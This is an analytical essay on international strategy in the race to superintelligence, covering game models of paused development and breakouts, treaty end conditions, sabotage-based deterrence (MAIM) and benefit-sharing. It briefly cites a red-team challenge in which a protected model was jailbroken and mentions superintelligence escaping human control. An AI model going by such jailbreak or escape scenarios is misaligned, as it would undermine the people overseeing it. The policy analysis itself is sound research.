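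The risks in the game also differ from those in Gan's own simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. With Gan's figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather let the follower win than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, each side gains so little from restraint that the agreement fails almost immediately.

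Monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so if each country expects the other to cheat, both will. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each country does better by complying only if it is confident enough that the other will too. If the two sides adopt the most monitoring they would accept, Gan's payoffs imply that each should comply at the start if it thinks the other is at least 36% likely to comply. By month 18, the follower has to be at least 92% sure that the leader will comply.

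A government might also cheat against its own interest, perhaps because it values winning more than its rival thinks. The least monitoring that deters a breakout would still let an attempt at the start succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

On the other hand, the model may exaggerate what a cheater achieves, because it treats overtaking the leader as decisive. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the end of the period first, in month 39.6. Once in front, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. Breaking out therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself,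 for example to threaten the leader militarily while it is still waiting.

Gan also assumes the cheater can restart its whole national programme in secret. Under Plan A, nearly all chips would be in data centres with foreign auditors, so a secret project might have only the hidden 1.5%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project's own research would run at about an eighth of normal speed. The simple formula for catch-up time then gives about 26 months instead of 12. If inspectors sent every new chip to an audited site, the hidden stock wouldn't grow, which would remove the reason the window shrinks.

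Plan A's pause could therefore last much longer than Gan's, but only if the auditors are as good as Plan A assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million frontier AI chips to remain untraced. That is about 5% of the world's total, more than three times the share Plan A allows for.

### How should a pause end?

In Gan's example, the pause ends on a date fixed in advance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks at what else might end a pause. Finke examined the main arms control and environmental treaties and found that none defines the conditions under which it would have served its purpose. They mostly set a term or include a procedure for members to leave.

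Finke assumes a limit on training compute that governments raise in steps, and grades the conditions that might trigger each increase:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
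| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date is the simplest option, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Companies that are confident governments won't renew the agreement can also spend the last months preparing to go as fast as possible when it ends. Governments might have to restrict these preparations as well, which would be harder to enforce. People who want the limit gone would also know when to lobby against renewal.

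Gan's model shows what that preparation could lead to. After 36 months the leader has 64 times as much compute as when it stopped, and covers in 3.6 months what would have taken it 18. In the model, the risk of each advance doesn't depend on how quickly it comes, so a fast restart is more dangerous than a slow one only because it leaves less time for safety research. That is hard to believe, because governments would need weeks to understand a new AI model, and at this speed the next one would already be in training. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would avoid some of this.

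A known end date has the advantage of discouraging cheating near the end of the pause. A follower that needs six months to catch up gains little by breaking out three months before the leader restarts. In Gan's main example, a pause of slightly less than a year would keep the leader ahead even if it never detected a breakout. A second term would have to be shorter, at most about eight and a half months, and could begin only after both sides had checked that nobody cheated during the first. These time limits protect the leader from the follower but do nothing for a follower that fears the leader.

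Plan A ends its pause only once people are very certain that the AI systems have the goals their makers intended. Plan A's guess is that this could be around 2040. Those systems then get the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. In the story they start building superintelligence soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says they should have until 2100 if they want that long to be sure it is safe. This requirement is closest to Finke's condition of enough progress on safety and preparedness, which tracks the danger best but is also the hardest to define. A council of experts might judge when AI was safe enough, but governments could disagree with it about which dangers matter. Tests are easier to define, but a model can pass one and still fail later. In one that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers,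 and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions for relaxing the limit later. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. This gives researchers time to learn what safety requires, but a member that wants the agreement to end only needs to keep rejecting proposals.

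Any member could also leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete, and chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A longer notice period might let the outsider get ahead. But a short one gives the other members little time to prepare when one leaves, and by the third year of Gan's pause the follower could catch up in little more than four months.

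## Could threats or shared benefits remove the reason to build first?

A government that can't rely on an agreement could still try to change what its rivals gain by building first. It could threaten to wreck any project that came too close to superintelligence, or promise that whoever came second would be safe and share in the gains. In the two-period example, a threat lowers the chance that a rival finishes first, while sharing makes finishing second more valuable.

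### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that powerful states will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They expect states to sabotage any such project before it is finished, and the threat of sabotage to discourage states from starting one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

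The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

For this to work, states must be able to see and damage one another's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think both are possible today. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to supplement spying with inspections, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals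 think they are preparing a bid for dominance.

States also need to know what would provoke an attack. The main red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but a state practising MAIM acts before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the state therefore doesn't need to be able to strike back after losing, and that its rival doesn't need to know who carried out the sabotage.

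### Would the threat stop anyone?

A determined rival may have very little to lose by defying the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, argues that a state loses its programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try to build. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection to the proposal.

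The two-period example supports this objection but also suggests an answer. Suppose that a developer whose project is sabotaged ends up where it would have been if it had waited. If building now was the better choice without sabotage, the risk to the developer's own project doesn't change that, however high the risk is. But sabotage also stops rivals. With three able rivals and no sabotage, waiting is worth 0.69 and building now 0.70. If sabotage stops half of all attempts, waiting is worth 0.79. Waiting is then the better choice because rivals are less likely to build first, even though a failed attempt would leave the developer no worse off than waiting.

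Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to stop it permanently.

The red line is a bigger problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. But David Abecassis, as cited by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months or years.

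They also argue that a vague red line can be enough to deter an attack. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide power cut, whereas the automation of research happens gradually inside companies and is already well advanced at Anthropic. A rival would have to decide which stage justified an attack, and might disagree with the company about whether it had reached that stage.

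Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja aim only to delay whichever project looks most dangerous. That is easier, but several American companies are close to the frontier, and delaying one would leave the others running.

Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other obsessively and could start a war over a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least lets states signal their concerns before fighting. Their reply is only partly convincing, because governments could instead adopt the policy Mazarr wants, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Preparing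 such attacks gives each side another reason to fear the other.

### Sabotage when projects are small

MAIM depends on projects being large. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, MAIM's key assumption is that there is a level of progress that rivals can detect, and can interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, projects to build one eventually become too small for satellites to spot. Rivals would then have trouble finding them, let alone sabotaging them.

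More parties would also be able to build. China and the United States can threaten each other because each knows who runs the other's main projects and has a great deal to lose. Neither can easily threaten a criminal group, and bombing a secret laboratory in a third country would be an attack on that country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise that deterrence between great powers doesn't solve this problem, and propose combining it with efforts to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. But falling costs make those efforts harder too, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, destroying the data centre doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere.

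How much this matters depends on what states fear. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China's risk of losing its power depends on how large a gap opens between its AI and America's, not on who reaches superintelligence a week earlier. Because the leader benefits from cheaper methods too, a project that could open a large gap would probably still need enormous data centres, and so would remain easy to find. If states instead fear that any superintelligence might escape human control, small projects matter as much as large ones.

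Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to work only for some years, until states have built something more stable. MAIM might not last that long if the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

### Attacking before losing the race

A state that expects to lose the race might attack without making a threat first. This would be a preventive attack of the kind Fearon and Powell described.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which such a war might start and judged the probability low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI quotes from RAND's study of preventive attack, which considers four things:

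- how large, fast and lasting the shift in power will be
- whether an attack would prevent it
- what the attack would cost
- whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway

A preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that using force to stop the shift is worthwhile. Leaders would be most tempted to attack if they thought AGI would bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expected the change to be rapid and the winner's lead to last.

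The four conditions are unlikely to all favour an attack at once. If each had an even chance of doing so, and they were independent, all four would favour an attack only about 6% of the time. But they are not independent, because a leader convinced that AGI will give a rival permanent dominance will accept greater losses and lower odds of success.

Leaders' beliefs therefore matter a great deal. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

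Those beliefs may be wrong. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop them all from reaching their targets. The rival could use submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, or smuggle bombs in by sea, and nobody could test such a complex operation against it beforehand. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second can still deter an invasion, so it has less reason to attack the winner or to race.

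In another chapter, Karl Mueller suggests that if China is content to follow, it might not want to stop American progress, since it could steal the research and put it to better use. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, since a frightened rival might attack. He notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate this, because doing so attracts investors.

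Countries further behind may be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, though they don't claim that either is likely. A state that already had AGI might have better weapons, and would no longer have to guess what the technology could do. Falling costs make this case more worrying. Each year more countries would come close to building AGI, so the first state to have it would need to attack repeatedly or accept the end of its monopoly. Building first would therefore not remove the danger of war, and might make war come sooner.

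### Making second place acceptable

Rivals have less reason to hurry if they expect to be safe and prosperous even when someone else wins. The leader could offer them several things that would reduce the gain from being first, each in a different way.

The most basic assurance is a promise not to use superintelligence to destroy other countries or overthrow their governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could make such a promise believable. The promise gives rivals no share of the economic gains, but it rules out the outcome they fear most.

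Shared access goes further by narrowing the gap between the leader's AI and everyone else's. Mueller mentions joint development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies. Plan A would share even more by making research public. Public research would leave little advantage in being first, but it would also give many more parties the knowledge to build dangerous AI if the agreement broke down.

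Guaranteed benefits, such as money or medicines, would avoid that problem because the leader could share them without sharing its models. No government has offered anything close to the 43% share that would make the leader cautious enough in Tan's example.

Members of a joint project would build superintelligence together, so none of them could come second to another. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s, is a possible model for ownership. Countries bought shares in it, and the United States began with a majority. A majority share in an AI project would let the leading country keep control, but the other members would have to trust it not to take over the project once it succeeded.

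Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are sceptical of a CERN for AI, which they treat as a form of monopoly. A powerful country left outside would have as much reason to sabotage it as to sabotage a purely American project. Mueller is a little more hopeful and suggests that even a group without China might reassure Chinese leaders if they thought America's allies would restrain it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. These terms are unusually clear, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify. In 2026, several companies thought they were close to automating AI research, but none of them dropped out to help another.

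### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

All these offers except immediate access require rivals to trust what the leader will do after it has won. Patell and Guest divide this commitment problem into two parts. One is the "power shift" problem. Today a leader might keep its word because it fears sanctions, wants allies or values its reputation, but these reasons would matter much less if superintelligence made it far stronger than everyone else. Even a large deposit might not help, because AI could make the economy grow so much that the deposit became trivial.

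The other problem is "type shift", meaning that a government's intentions can change. A president may sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or find overwhelming power more tempting than expected. Evidence that today's leaders are trustworthy is of little use in predicting such changes.

Patell and Guest therefore prefer measures that would make it difficult or impossible for a leader to break its promise, which they call "foreclosure guarantees". Some of the most effective depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. A simpler measure would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their models to follow. Rivals would need some way to check that the models followed these rules and that nobody would retrain them later.

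Patell and Guest think none of this would completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it. But a rival is unlikely to be so sure. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence can give a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States will get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then abuse its power. The overall risk is 10%. Measures that halved the chance of abuse would reduce the overall risk to 5%, which might be enough to prevent a war. The promise also only has to last until the rival catches up, if it ever does.

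Mueller advises offering benefits that continue for as long as the other side behaves well, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with civilian nuclear energy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a similar arrangement in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree on ways to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, such as using separate hardware. Companies that followed the rules could charge governments more and sell in markets closed to others.

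Arrangements to share benefits let the leader punish a follower by cutting off its share. A follower is less able to punish the leader, unless it controls something the leader still needs. Taiwan and the Netherlands, for example, could cut off the supply of chips or chipmaking machines, so the leader's promise to share with them might be easier to believe than a promise to a country with nothing to withhold. But a superintelligence might help the leader do without those supplies.

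### How the two approaches cope with falling costs

The table uses the two-period example to show how many able rivals it takes to make building now the better choice under each approach. Each rival again has a 0.1 chance of building before the developer. For sabotage, the percentage is the chance of stopping any one attempt. For sharing, it is the chance that the winner of a safe race divides the gains equally among everyone.

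| Chance that it works | Able rivals, with sabotage | Able rivals, with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 6 |
| 90% | 31 | 8 |
| 100% | never | never |

If both are equally reliable, sabotage lets a cautious developer tolerate more rivals. But the example assumes that sabotage never leads to war, and sabotage becomes less reliable as development costs fall. Suppose governments can stop 90% of attempts to build while projects need huge data centres, but only half once projects are small enough to hide. The number of rivals a cautious developer can tolerate then falls from 30 to five, just as more rivals become able to build.

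Sharing doesn't depend on finding anyone's data centre, so smaller projects don't directly make it less reliable. But the winner must give up more when there are more rivals. An equal split leaves it with 0.6 instead of 1 when there is one rival, and only 0.29 when there are eight, so it has more to gain by breaking its promise. These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty, because the winner can share some benefits without losing much. For example, it could publish the design of a vaccine it developed with AI and still use the design itself, but it couldn't share military power without losing some of its advantage.

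Falling costs might also give the leading states a reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of game models of the US–China race and finds that growing shared risks, including the spread of dangerous AI to others, could create the conditions for cooperation against that spread. The United States and China might then agree to share benefits with each other while keeping the technology from everyone else. Countries left out would still have a reason to build their own.

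A country can also make coming second less dangerous without relying on its rivals' promises. Mazarr recommends spreading out and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to keep working through attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever develops it. These measures are expensive, but many would help against small builders as well as great powers. They also conflict with MAIM, because a rival can no longer threaten a data centre that can survive its attack.
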